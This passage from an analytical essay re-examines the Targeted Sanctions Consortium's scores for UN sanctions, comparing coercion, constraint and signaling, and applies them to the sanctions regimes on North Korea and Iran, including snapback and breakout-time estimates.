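The report also gave an overall success rate of 31 percent. The consortium calculated this by adding the effective results (6 + 22 + 24 = 52) and dividing by 168, which is 56 episodes times three aims. But the Council did not pursue all three aims in every episode. The percentages for coercion imply that it was an aim in about 47 episodes, since the 6 successes are 13 percent of the total and the 29 failures are 62 percent. Similar arithmetic gives about 53 episodes for constraint. Only signaling was an aim in all 56.

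That makes about 156 attempts, of which 52, or 33 percent, succeeded. The difference is small, but the 31 percent figure counts episodes in which the Council never tried to coerce anyone as failures. An overall rate is not very informative anyway. Biersteker later warned that weighting the three aims equally inflates the average, since he considers coercion inherently harder than signaling.

### The later results

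*UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) describes the final data, which cover 63 episodes instead of 56. The rates below come from Biersteker's 2015 paper, which also uses 63 episodes.

| Aim (later data) | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective | Number effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% | 5 |
| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% | 16 |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% | 17 |

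This time Biersteker counted only the 175 attempts, of which 38, or about 22 percent, succeeded. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, since the percentages imply closer to 172 attempts and a breakdown elsewhere puts effective signaling at 25.4 percent, a difference of one episode.

Constraint and signaling still succeed nearly three times as often as coercion, compared with slightly more than three times in 2012. But the success rate for constraint has fallen from 42 percent to 27 percent, so quoting the 2012 figure today makes constraint look much more reliable than it does in the consortium's later data. The coercion rate is based on so few successes that one more would raise it by about two percentage points.

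### Why the rates fell

The obvious explanation is that the consortium added episodes that had gone badly. The 2012 study left out Iraq, Lebanon, Rwanda, and Ethiopia and Eritrea, partly because some of those sanctions were limited in scope and partly because fieldwork was difficult and money was short. The later list includes all four. Lebanon was bound to lower the average because the Council authorized sanctions there but never imposed them.

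New failures can explain only part of the fall in success rates, because they lower the percentage of successes but not the number, which also fell, from 22 to 16 for constraint and from 24 to 17 for signaling. If all 22 constraint successes had remained in the count, the later rate would have been about 37 percent (22 of 59), so new cases account for at most five of the 15 points by which the rate fell. The same calculation for signaling gives 38 percent, compared with the 27 percent the consortium reported.

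The definition of "effective" didn't change either. The 2012 report and the codebook both require an outcome of at least 4 and a contribution of at least 3. The remaining possibilities are that researchers lowered some scores when they reviewed the cases, redrew the boundaries of some episodes so that several successes became one or disappeared, or did both. The published totals are not enough to tell which mattered more.

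The percentages also imply that ineffective attempts at coercion rose from 29 to about 40, although the consortium had added only about three attempts, while mixed results fell from about 12 to five. A difference in definition may explain part of this. In 2012 the consortium described "mixed" as a score of 3, but under the codebook an outcome of 3 is ineffective if the UN contributed little. A stricter reading of the contribution rule would move results from mixed to ineffective, but it wouldn't explain the drop in successes.

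Revising the scores was reasonable. The 2012 report promised further review, and it would be more worrying if a project that scored thousands of items had never revised any. But the size of the revision is a useful measure of how soft the scores are. The same group of researchers applied the same threshold to mostly the same sanctions and found about a quarter fewer successes at constraint.

### Where the successes are

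Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the problem the sanctions addressed. In the later data, Biersteker finds effective constraint in two-thirds of the episodes about terrorism but only a fifth of those about armed conflict. None of the seven episodes about nuclear proliferation, in Iran and North Korea, was effective for any aim. The counterterrorism sanctions had the unusual advantage of working through banks. According to Biersteker, they virtually halted al-Qaida's ability to move money across borders through the formal banking system after 2001.

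Constraint has also helped reduce fighting without a ceasefire. Biersteker counts 31 episodes in which the Council wanted a ceasefire, and sanctions were effective for at least one aim in ten of them. In seven of those ten, the parties could no longer fight as intensely as before. In Angola, for example, the arms and diamond embargoes deprived UNITA of what it needed to keep fighting. Biersteker found direct evidence that sanctions had helped bring about a ceasefire in only three cases, two in Sierra Leone and one in Liberia.

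Coercion had few successes. The rates in Biersteker's breakdown imply one in counterterrorism, presumably Libya, and four in armed conflict. Those four are probably the four cases he describes in which sanctions appear to have coerced a target during the enforcement of a peace agreement. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Côte d'Ivoire held elections they had already agreed to hold. Rebels in Sierra Leone let UN peacekeepers into their territory, and Eritrea stopped sending weapons to al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group in Somalia.

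In each of these cases the Council wanted something specific that outsiders could check, and the target could do it without immediately giving up power. Gbagbo did lose the presidency in the Ivorian election, but he may well have expected to win. Five cases are not many, but they fit Biersteker and van Bergeijk's argument that targets more readily accept narrow demands.

### What went with success

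In 2012 the Targeted Sanctions Consortium also compared effective and ineffective episodes for each aim. These comparisons use the preliminary classification, which includes at least six constraint successes and seven signaling successes that later counts no longer included, so they are best read as leads for further study.

Coercion was effective more often when the demands were narrow. It was also effective more often when the Council named its targets at once, included the government's key supporters among them and acted after a regional organization had already imposed sanctions. The Council did not need to be unanimous. Attempts to coerce rebels and terrorist groups failed more often than attempts to coerce government leaders.

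Effective constraint depended more on administration. Every effective episode had a sanctions committee, and effective episodes also more often had expert panels, reports from member states, a clear statement of who had the authority to enforce the measures, and evidence of enforcement. Targeting one side also helped. Early in several African wars, the Council imposed an arms embargo on all sides, and it got better results when it later focused on a particular faction.

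Agreement within the Council seemed to matter only for signaling. Effective signals tended to come from unanimous votes, with few reservations from the permanent members, and from sanctions that took effect immediately and named individuals.

Commodity bans, especially on diamonds, were more common in the effective episodes for all three aims. Arms embargoes, the UN's most frequently used measure, were among the least effective when the Council imposed them without commodity bans or sanctions on individuals. The consortium's example was Somalia, where an arms embargo came late, was imposed alone and did little. One plausible reason is that a diamond ban reduces a rebel group's income, while an arms embargo leaves the group with money it can usually use to buy smuggled weapons.

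The consortium stressed that all of these are correlations. With only six coercion successes and more than 280 variables, many variables will distinguish the successes by chance. The promising features also tend to occur together. Much of the UN's experience with diamond bans comes from a few African wars, notably in Angola, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Those wars often also involved regional organizations, peacekeepers or war crimes courts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the diamond ban from that of the other interventions.

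Expert panels may make sanctions work better by exposing smugglers, but their reports are also among the researchers' main sources, so researchers can find more evidence of success in episodes that had a panel. The Council also came to appoint panels routinely as it gained experience, so any link between panels and success would partly reflect whatever else it learned over the years.

Some of the correlations would make bad advice. The consortium found more evidence of evasion in episodes of effective constraint and signaling than in ineffective ones, presumably because targets have little reason to evade sanctions that do not hurt them. In the later data, Biersteker found serious diplomacy under way in all of the ineffective episodes but only 87.5 percent of the effective ones. The exceptions were two al-Qaida episodes, in which the Council did not want to negotiate with anyone.

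## Whether the scores show that constraint is easier

Sue Eckert, the consortium's co-leader, thought the public misunderstood what sanctions are for. People call them ineffective because they rarely change policy, she said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Watson panel evaluates U.N. sanctions* (2013), but they do better at constraining and signaling. That is a fair description of the consortium's scores, but it doesn't establish that constraint is easier than coercion, or that a government facing a stubborn target should cut off the target's supplies instead of trying to change its mind.

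The argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Coercion works only if the target gives in.
2. Constraint needs only suppliers, banks and shippers to refuse, whatever the target wants.
3. Targets that are committed to a cause rarely give in.
4. Constraint should therefore succeed more often than coercion, at least against committed targets.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk support the third premise. They consider strongly ideological targets "almost impossible to coerce" because these targets could lose their supporters if they gave in. *What Makes Sanctions Effective?*, a blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a think tank, makes the point about suppliers in economic terms. If nobody will sell the target something, the price is in effect infinite, and it makes no difference how much the target would pay.

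This argument understates what constraint requires. Nearly every important supplier has to refuse, and one that keeps selling can undo the effort of the rest. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that secondary sanctions, which penalize those who help the target, appeared highly effective, though the Council seldom used them. A sender that needs secondary sanctions still has to coerce the suppliers. This is usually easier than coercing the target, because a bank or a neighboring government cares less about the target's cause than the target does.

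Commitment is also a problem for constraint. Rebels who would rather die than surrender will probably pay a smuggler three times the normal price, or make do with worse weapons, as the Adam Smith Institute acknowledges. So a target's commitment is a good reason to prefer constraint if the sender can cut off the supply, but a much weaker one if the sender can only raise its price.

### A lower bar for constraint

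Constraint looks easier than coercion partly because the consortium's scales require less of it for the same score. The Council's sanctions can score a 4 for constraint if a militia pays noticeably more for weapons and changes its tactics slightly, even if it goes on fighting. If the same militia makes significant concessions but refuses the main demand, the sanctions score only a 3 for coercion. On both scales, sanctions need at least a 4 to count as effective.

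One can check how much this matters by lowering the threshold for success to an outcome score of 3, which adds the mixed results to the effective ones.

| Lowest outcome that counts as success | Coerce / constrain, 2012 data | Coerce / constrain, later data |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for both (the consortium's rule) | 13% / 42% | 10% / 27% |
| 3 for coercion, 4 for constraint | 39% / 42% | 20% / 27% |
| 3 for both | 39% / 57% | 20% / 44% |

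Constraint scores higher than coercion in every row, but the difference in the middle row is small. In the later data it is seven percentage points, which three or four more successful attempts at coercion would close. Concessions and costs have no common unit, so nobody can prove which row makes the fairest comparison. The middle row is defensible, though, since most diplomats would presumably value significant concessions at least as highly as a minor change of strategy.

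The consortium could reply that it scored each aim against that aim's own purpose. Constraint is a modest aim, so a modest result fulfills it. This is a good defense of the scores, but it also means that constraint is easier partly by definition.

Haiti shows how little sanctions can do and still be scored as effective at constraining their target. In 1991 soldiers led by General Raoul Cédras overthrew the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. In June 1993 the Council banned sales of oil and arms to Haiti and froze the regime's funds, and less than three weeks later Cédras signed an agreement to let Aristide return. The Council suspended the sanctions in August, then restored them in October after the army broke the agreement. The consortium scored constraint in Haiti in 1993 as effective, even though the regime had felt no material constraint.

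The score makes some sense because the Targeted Sanctions Consortium counts "political options" among the resources that constraint can limit, along with money, arms and expertise, so a ruler with fewer political choices can count as constrained. But if Cédras signed because he feared running out of oil, the sanctions worked by changing his decision, which is coercion. Counting this as constraint too would credit constraint with a success that was not caused by an actual shortage.

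Carnegie Endowment's *Sanctions Decade* (2000), which summarizes another expert study, is much harsher about Haiti. It blames hesitation, inconsistency and poor enforcement, and concludes that the sanctions "eventually failed altogether" before governments turned to military force. The verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, because the consortium scored each episode separately and left out the comprehensive embargo of 1994. But a list of constraint successes that includes Haiti doesn't show that Aristide returned only after an American-led force had landed.

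### Higher costs and lost capabilities

Raising the cost of an activity is different from keeping a target from carrying it out. Suppose a group needs a quantity *Q* of some material, spends *B* dollars a month on it, and pays *p* dollars per unit. It can buy *B/p* units a month, so it will have enough after *Qp/B* months. If sanctions triple the price, the group can still get enough, but it will take three times as long.

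How much the delay matters depends on the activity. An army has to keep replacing the ammunition it fires, so if the price triples and its budget stays the same, it can fire only a third as much for as long as the sanctions last. A group building a single bomb needs to gather the material only once. Tripling the price turns a two-year project into a six-year one, but the group still gets its bomb, and gets it sooner if it finds a bigger budget or a cheaper smuggler.

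The consortium's scale does not separate these cases. A target that can no longer carry out the forbidden activity qualifies for a 4 or a 5, but a target that carries on despite financial difficulty can also qualify. The scale can also understate constraint, because a slight increase in cost might stop a target that could barely afford its project.

The consortium scored the sanctions on al-Qaida after 2001 as effective at constraining it, and they largely shut the group out of the formal banking system. Yet its affiliates later took territory. Its Yemeni branch captured the town of Zinjibar in 2011, and its North African branch and allied groups controlled much of northern Mali in 2012. The Islamic State, which began as al-Qaida's branch in Iraq, took Mosul in 2014. Groups like these can fund themselves through ransoms, looting and local taxes, none of which requires a foreign bank. According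 to The Soufan Center's *Assessing the Utility of the UN's Terrorism Sanctions Regime 20 Years after 9/11* (2024), the sanctions remained the Security Council's favored option even as the number, location and nature of terrorist attacks changed significantly.

The score has a reasonable defense, but one that makes the success narrower. A defender could point out that the Council was trying to stop a network that had attacked New York and Washington, and that al-Qaida never managed another attack on that scale. The affiliates raised their own money, and the Islamic State had broken with al-Qaida before it took Mosul. The sanctions closed one important channel for money, but that is not evidence that they kept the movement as a whole below any particular level of strength.

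Angola is a better example of a target losing a capability. According to the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, UN monitoring disrupted UNITA's supply lines, and an offensive that began in December 2001 ended with the death of UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, the following February. A truce followed in March, and UNITA dismantled its armed wing in August. The sanctions only had to leave UNITA too weak to hold off the Angolan army. The strength a group needs in a war depends partly on its enemy, but a laboratory building a weapon in peacetime isn't under attack. The consortium found no effective constraint in any of its nuclear episodes.

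### What else was weakening the target

Because the UN never uses sanctions alone, any success in coercing or constraining might be due more to something else. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that effective coercion tended to occur alongside peacekeepers and referrals to international courts, and effective constraint alongside military force, court referrals and programs to disarm fighters.

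The problem is probably worse for constraint, though. War itself raises costs, causes shortages and forces armies to change strategy, which is most of what the constraint scale measures. A regime under heavy attack could reach a 4 or a 5 from the fighting alone, and researchers would then only have to judge that sanctions had reinforced it. Coercion more often involves a dated decision, such as handing over a suspect, that researchers can compare with the Council's demands.

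Liberia in 2003, the consortium's model case of effective constraint, illustrates the difficulty. Rebels backed by Guinea had come within ten kilometers of the capital in March, two months before the episode began. In June a war crimes court in Sierra Leone announced its indictment of President Taylor. The timber ban, which Taylor blamed for depriving the country of revenue, took effect only on July 7, about five weeks before he left for exile. Some buyers may have left before it took effect, and the older bans on arms and diamonds had had more time to work. Taylor also complained about the arms embargo, and that complaint is more convincing because he was losing a war. But the timber ban probably did little compared with a rebel army outside the capital.

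The consortium used its contribution score to try to separate the effect of sanctions from that of other factors. In his testimony, published on openparliament.ca, Biersteker stressed that the researchers published their reasons as well as the scores.

The consortium's method is better than that of much sanctions research. Peksen's *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work?* (2019) criticizes the field for four shortcomings, which Alves dos Reis summarizes as a bias toward the sender, static data, models that fit only states, and the study of sanctions in isolation. The consortium does not study sanctions in isolation, and it partly addresses the problems of static data and state-only models by dividing regimes into episodes and including rebels and terrorist groups. But its judgment about what would have happened without sanctions is still an educated guess, since nobody can observe how,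 for example, the Liberian war would have gone without the embargo.

### Few cases, scored by experts

With so few successes, some of the gap between constraint and coercion could be luck. The later percentages correspond to roughly 5 successes in 50 attempts at coercion and 16 in 59 at constraint. If the attempts were independent and the two aims were equally likely to succeed, a gap at least this wide would occur two or three times in a hundred. That would normally count as decent evidence of a real difference.

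However, the attempts are not independent. The 63 episodes come from only 23 country regimes, and episodes in the same country often involve the same leaders, smugglers and neighbors. Most episodes also appear in both counts. A simple test like this one therefore gives only a rough idea of the true uncertainty, which is hard to calculate.

Expert judgment adds another kind of uncertainty, as the later drop in constraint successes suggests. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium also says that its data on impacts and evasion are "largely anecdotal". Publishing the reasons for a score lets others challenge it, but doesn't show how often a second team, working independently, would give the same score.

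Scoring errors need not favor either aim, but constraint is easier to score generously. Anyone can see whether a country has held an election, but it takes judgment to decide whether a rebel group's costs have risen "slightly" or enough to earn a 4. The people making those judgments included officials who had worked on sanctions. Eckert told the Brown Daily Herald that she hoped the research would debunk myths about sanctions. That hope is neither improper nor evidence that anyone inflated a score, but it is a reason to want scores from people with no stake in the answer.

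Replacing expert judgment with numbers would not solve the problem. REDRESS's *Evaluating Targeted Sanctions* (2023), a framework from a human rights organization, argues that purely quantitative measures, such as the amount of money frozen, are hard to obtain and give an inaccurate picture of what sanctions do. A ten-million-dollar freeze might cripple one militia and barely affect another. Having two teams score the sanctions independently would help more than better numerical data.

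Alves dos Reis took another approach to the small number of cases. One paper in his thesis studies constraint and signaling in civil wars using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with success. This is a sensible way to learn when constraint works, but the paper leaves out coercion, so it cannot show which aim is easier. The thesis is also not really an outside check on the consortium, because Biersteker supervised it.

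### Which cases reach the Council

The Council imposes sanctions only when no permanent member vetoes them. Most of its targets have been rebels or fairly weak governments that depend on imported weapons and on exports like diamonds. Such targets are easier to cut off than a large industrial state with powerful allies. Dependence also matters for coercion. Using a different database, Biersteker and van Bergeijk find that sanctions changed behavior almost half the time when trade with the sender exceeded 10 percent of the target's economy, compared with a third of the time overall.

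Selection also makes coercion look less effective than it is. A target that gives in to a threat never has sanctions imposed on it, so the consortium's data cannot include that success. Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider threats more effective than sanctions themselves, and say that sanctions are imposed when a bluff has failed on both sides. The data are therefore missing many of the targets that were easiest to coerce. Constraint has no similar gap, because a threat alone doesn't cut off a target's supplies.

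Alves dos Reis, who built a model of which civil wars the Council chooses to sanction, calls selection bias "the perennial curse" of sanctions research. The overlap between coercion and constraint in the consortium's data limits this problem. If coercion was an aim in about 50 of the 63 episodes and constraint in about 59, then at least 46 episodes had both aims (50 + 59 − 63 = 46). The Council mostly pursued both aims against the same targets with the same sanctions, rather than using coercion on hard targets and constraint on soft ones.

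But because of this overlap, the data can't show a government how a policy of pure denial would compare with one of pressure and bargaining. The Council hardly ever separated the two approaches. At most 13 episodes had constraint without coercion, and at most four had coercion without constraint. One of those four, Libya after 1999, was a success.

### Whether extra aims rescue failed policies

A more cynical objection is that governments can use the three aims to call a failed sanction a success. Biersteker and van Bergeijk write that failure to coerce is "not necessarily a failure in policy", because the sanction may have constrained the target or sent a useful signal.

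The more aims a sanction has, the better its chance of achieving at least one. If each of three aims had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Biersteker counts a ceasefire episode as effective if the sanctions achieved at least one aim, which helps explain why his count is so much higher than the number of ceasefires he could link to sanctions.

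But the objection mostly fails as a criticism of the consortium's main results. The consortium reports each aim separately, so success at signaling does not raise the score for coercion. It also found much less success at coercion than Hufbauer and his colleagues did, which suggests the researchers were not trying to make sanctions look good.

The objection is stronger when applied to how the Targeted Sanctions Consortium identified the Council's aims. The consortium let researchers infer constraint from the design of the measures. Almost any ban on weapons, oil or diamonds looks designed to constrain, so they found that aim in nearly every episode. This gives most sanctions a second way to succeed, whether or not the diplomats intended to constrain the target. Diplomats also sometimes include demands that they don't expect the target to meet, and each of these lowers the success rate for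 coercion.

A stricter test would judge each episode only by its principal aim, which the database also records. Better still, governments could state the aim when they impose the sanctions. Herbert and Bird Ruiz-Benitez de Lugo treat coercion and constraint as "designation objectives", meaning goals of the decision to put someone on a sanctions list. If the Council had said in advance that it wanted to halve a rebel group's diamond income within two years, researchers could check whether that happened, and no one could quietly change the goal afterwards.

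### The strongest claim the scores support

The UN has more often made a forbidden activity harder to carry out than it has persuaded a target to meet its demands, even when it pursued both aims against the same target. This holds in both versions of the data and at every threshold for success in the table above, though the gap ranges from three to 29 percentage points.

The scores don't show that a coalition can keep a target below a fixed level of capability more easily than it can change the target's behavior, because the consortium didn't measure that. Even by the consortium's more generous standard, constraint was ineffective in 56 percent of attempts. The 27 percent success rate for constraint is probably closer to an upper bound than an estimate for a sender that has to hold a target below a threshold without help from an army opposing the target.

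## What UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran achieved under each aim

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb on October 9, 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Iran had no bomb when the Council first sanctioned it that December, and it has no known bomb today. The Council was trying to reverse a weapons program that had already produced a bomb in North Korea, and to stop Iran from building one. All seven of the consortium's nuclear episodes come from these two countries, and none was effective for any aim.

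A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at great speed to raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and about 90 percent for a bomb. North Korea and Iran both have uranium in the ground. Their main needs from abroad are special metals, electronics, machine tools and money, so an embargo can slow the work but cannot take away the raw material.

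### The consortium's scores

The table gives the outcome scores for three episodes, with the codebook's meaning in brackets.

| Episode | Coercion | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2006–09 | 3 (significant concessions) | 2 (mostly a nuisance) |
| North Korea, 2009–13 | 1 (little or no change in behavior) | 3 (slightly higher costs, delays or rerouted trade) |
| Iran, first episode | 2 (talks that might be stalling) | 1 (no discernible constraint) |

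Signaling scored 3 in the first episode for each country, which means the Council had stated the norm and the target suffered some stigma. Sanctions need an outcome score of at least 4 to count as effective, so a 3 could only be rated mixed or ineffective, depending on the contribution scores.

North Korea made concessions in the first episode. In February 2007, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it agreed to shut the Yongbyon reactor, the source of its plutonium. It shut the reactor that July, let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and blew up the cooling tower in 2008. UN sanctions were probably only part of the reason. The other governments had offered fuel oil, and the United States helped North Korea recover about $25 million that a Macau bank had frozen in 2005 after an American warning.

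The concessions also didn't last. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, and it expelled the inspectors after the Council condemned the launch. It tested a second bomb in May. The score of 3 for coercion therefore reflects steps that North Korea had largely reversed by the time the Council tightened the sanctions in June.

The second episode provides better evidence about constraint. The Council widened the arms embargo, called on states to inspect suspicious cargo, and set up a panel of experts to investigate violations. The constraint score rose from 2 to 3. But in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American nuclear scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, which gave it a second route to a bomb. In December 2012 it put a satellite into orbit with a rocket whose technology could also be used in a long-range missile.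 These advances are consistent with the higher constraint score, because a program can become more dangerous even as it becomes more expensive.

The coders thought Iran's first episode was too short for constraint to have worked. That's fair, because a ban on new parts does not remove the parts a country already has. But more time did not stop the program. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 by late 2013, after four rounds of UN sanctions. The UN's expert panel on Iran reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing the purchase of some critical items while enrichment continued. This is evidence of delay, but it comes from people whose job was to monitor the sanctions, and they did not quantify the delay.

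### North Korea since 2013

Until 2016 the sanctions concentrated on weapons, luxury goods and the people and firms behind the program. After North Korea's fourth and fifth nuclear tests that year, and a much larger sixth test in September 2017, the Council targeted the wider economy. It banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year, and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. China and Russia voted for all of these measures. South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korean exports fell from $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018.

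A fall of more than 90 percent in exports could well rate a 4 for constraint on the consortium's scale. But in 2017, as the Council was imposing these bans, North Korea tested its first missiles able to reach the United States. It had already solved the main technical problems, so the sanctions could only limit how many weapons it built and how good they became.

The best evidence that the bans hurt North Korea comes from the Hanoi summit in February 2019. Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon, and his foreign minister said that North Korea had asked in return for relief from five UN resolutions, all from 2016 and 2017. Governments don't usually bargain for relief from sanctions that barely affect them. President Trump refused because the offer didn't cover other nuclear sites, and the talks failed.

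This may have been coercion that nearly worked and might have succeeded with better bargaining. North Korea had also stopped testing nuclear bombs and long-range missiles, and it did not resume long-range missile tests until 2022. The less hopeful reading is that Kim, who had declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, could pause testing while he sought sanctions relief. He never offered to give up the weapons themselves. The second reading seems more likely, though the two are compatible, because the sanctions may have been strong enough to make him willing to give up part of the program but not all of it.

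Evasion also weakened the bans. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, observes that helpers overseas let North Korea avoid the full force of UN and American measures. Ships transferred oil and coal at sea, and hackers stole cryptocurrency, which doesn't pass through customs. In its last report, the UN panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion, more than North Korea's total exports in 2016. The sanctions' effect is harder to estimate from January 2020, when North Korea closed its own borders because of the pandemic and cut its trade further than the Council had.

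The coalition split over other matters. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea for the first time. Russia then began buying North Korean shells and missiles, which the arms embargo forbids. On March 28, 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April after nearly 15 years. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for renewal each year. Russia was also likely to be a subject of the panel's next reports.

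Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. The team continues some of the panel's work by investigating and publishing reports. But its members are the United States and its allies or close partners, so its findings are easier to dismiss as one side's case than those of the UN panel, which included experts from China and Russia. The UN panel's reports were often blunter than one would expect from such a mixed group, and they reached the Council with a formal standing that the new team's reports lack.

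The sanctions remain legally in force, and Russia does not dispute this. But Russia, which has a veto on the Security Council, now buys North Korean weapons, and in 2024 it signed a mutual defense treaty with Pyongyang. This has weakened the signal the sanctions send. In September 2025 Kim stood beside Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin at a military parade in Beijing, which is hard to reconcile with international isolation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more.

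### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran is the better case for coercion. In July 2015 it agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped out or diluted nearly all its enriched uranium, and accepted much closer inspection. The relief began in January 2016. The consortium's data end before the deal, so the dismal record they show for nuclear sanctions leaves out the most important concession either country made.

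The Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment, but under the deal Iran kept enriching at a low level. The consortium might have scored this a 3, for significant concessions, or a 4, for coming close to the core of the demand on different terms. A 4 seems right if the core of the demand was to keep Iran from a bomb, but too generous if it was to end enrichment.

The contribution score is even harder to assign. Iran's oil exports fell by about half after the EU stopped buying its oil in 2012 and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with its central bank. UN sanctions did less direct damage, but they gave the Europeans and Asian buyers a legal and political basis for going further, which would support a 3 for reinforcing other measures.

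The senders also lowered their demand when American negotiators accepted in 2013 that Iran would keep some enrichment. That same year, Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the country's isolation. Sanctions made relief valuable to Iran, but the deal might well have been impossible without either of these changes. Biersteker and van Bergeijk regard Iran as a case where sanctions that had failed as a threat created a new baseline, so that lifting them could serve as a reward. On that view, the years of apparently fruitless pressure helped give the senders something to offer.

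In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them until July 2019. Governments still dispute who broke the deal. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, an account of a Council meeting in September 2025, reports that France's representative pointed to Iran's violations since 2019, and that China's replied that American pressure had deprived Iran of the promised benefits and left it "no choice".

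The order of events supports China's account of how the breakdown began, but it does less to explain why Iran went as far as it did. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above what its power reactor needs, and restricted inspections. Still, a government that complies and loses its sanctions relief anyway has reason to doubt the next offer, and so does every other potential target.

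### The return of UN sanctions

The negotiators of 2015 had foreseen that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated. They therefore wrote a mechanism called "snapback" into Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. It works as follows:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Council that another party is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that *continues* the relief.
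3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but under snapback it can veto only the continuation of sanctions relief. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the Council's members held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the nuclear deal.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Britain said the three had offered Iran an extension if it cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. On September 19, four Security Council members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time by the same margin (United Nations,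 *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). According to the UN Secretariat, the sanctions returned on September 27.

Snapback made it possible to impose sanctions over a veto, but it didn't solve the problem of enforcing them. Russia's deputy ambassador declared any attempt to revive the old resolutions "null and void". Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst in Washington quoted by RFE/RL (2025), said he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel of experts.

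The panel that monitors UN sanctions on Iran was legally restored, but appointing its members required consensus in the Security Council, so it had none for a year. On September 17, 2026, Russia and China vetoed the extension of its mandate, with eleven members in favor, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The committee that oversees the sanctions was also deadlocked. United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a meeting in June 2026 that began with a vote on whether to hold it. The United States complained there that two members were blocking the committee's regular report, and Liberia suggested that the UN Secretariat report in the meantime. The deadlock continued in September, according to Kossaify (2026) in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog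 refers Iran to Security Council*.

Russia argues that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025 and that the Council has finished with the matter, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. France answers that snapback had legally restored the earlier resolutions three weeks before. France has the better case, since the mechanism required only a notification and a failed vote, and both happened. But this makes little difference to a Chinese refinery whose government tells it that no UN sanctions exist. This is worse than the situation with North Korea, where Russia breaks the sanctions but still formally accepts them.

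After the veto, the United States said it would focus on appointing a chair for the committee and updating the list of targets. By October 1 it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). A body without Russia and China could publish evidence, as the team for North Korea does, but it could not make either government act on that evidence.

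### Delay, warning time and prevention

Estimates of how long Iran would need for a bomb mostly refer to its "breakout time", the time it would take to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to rush. Building a working weapon would then take months or more. The American government's estimates changed as follows.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Situation |
|---|---|---|
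| 2013 | 2 to 3 months | UN, American and EU sanctions, before any deal |
| 2016 | About a year | Deal in force |
| Early 2023 | About 12 days | American sanctions, no UN sanctions on the nuclear program as a whole |

The deal lengthened Iran's breakout time by nine or ten months. This gave other governments more warning and more time to respond, but it doesn't mean that the deal delayed an Iranian bomb by the same amount. The delay is better measured by how long Iran stayed within the limits, which was about three and a half years from January 2016. That is a larger gain than any that can be confidently attributed to the embargo on parts, but roughly a third of the ten years that the main limits on centrifuges were supposed to last.

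The fall to 12 days is so steep because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. The useful isotope starts at 0.7 percent of the uranium, so centrifuges have to process a huge amount of unwanted material to raise its share. Uranium at 60 percent has already had about 99 percent of the separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, that it needs to reach 90 percent. A constraint on centrifuges is therefore much less effective once the target has a stockpile. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), citing the agency's latest report, gives an estimate of 440.9 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent in Iran on June 13, 2025. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that about 42 kilograms could yield one bomb after further enrichment, so this would be enough for about ten.

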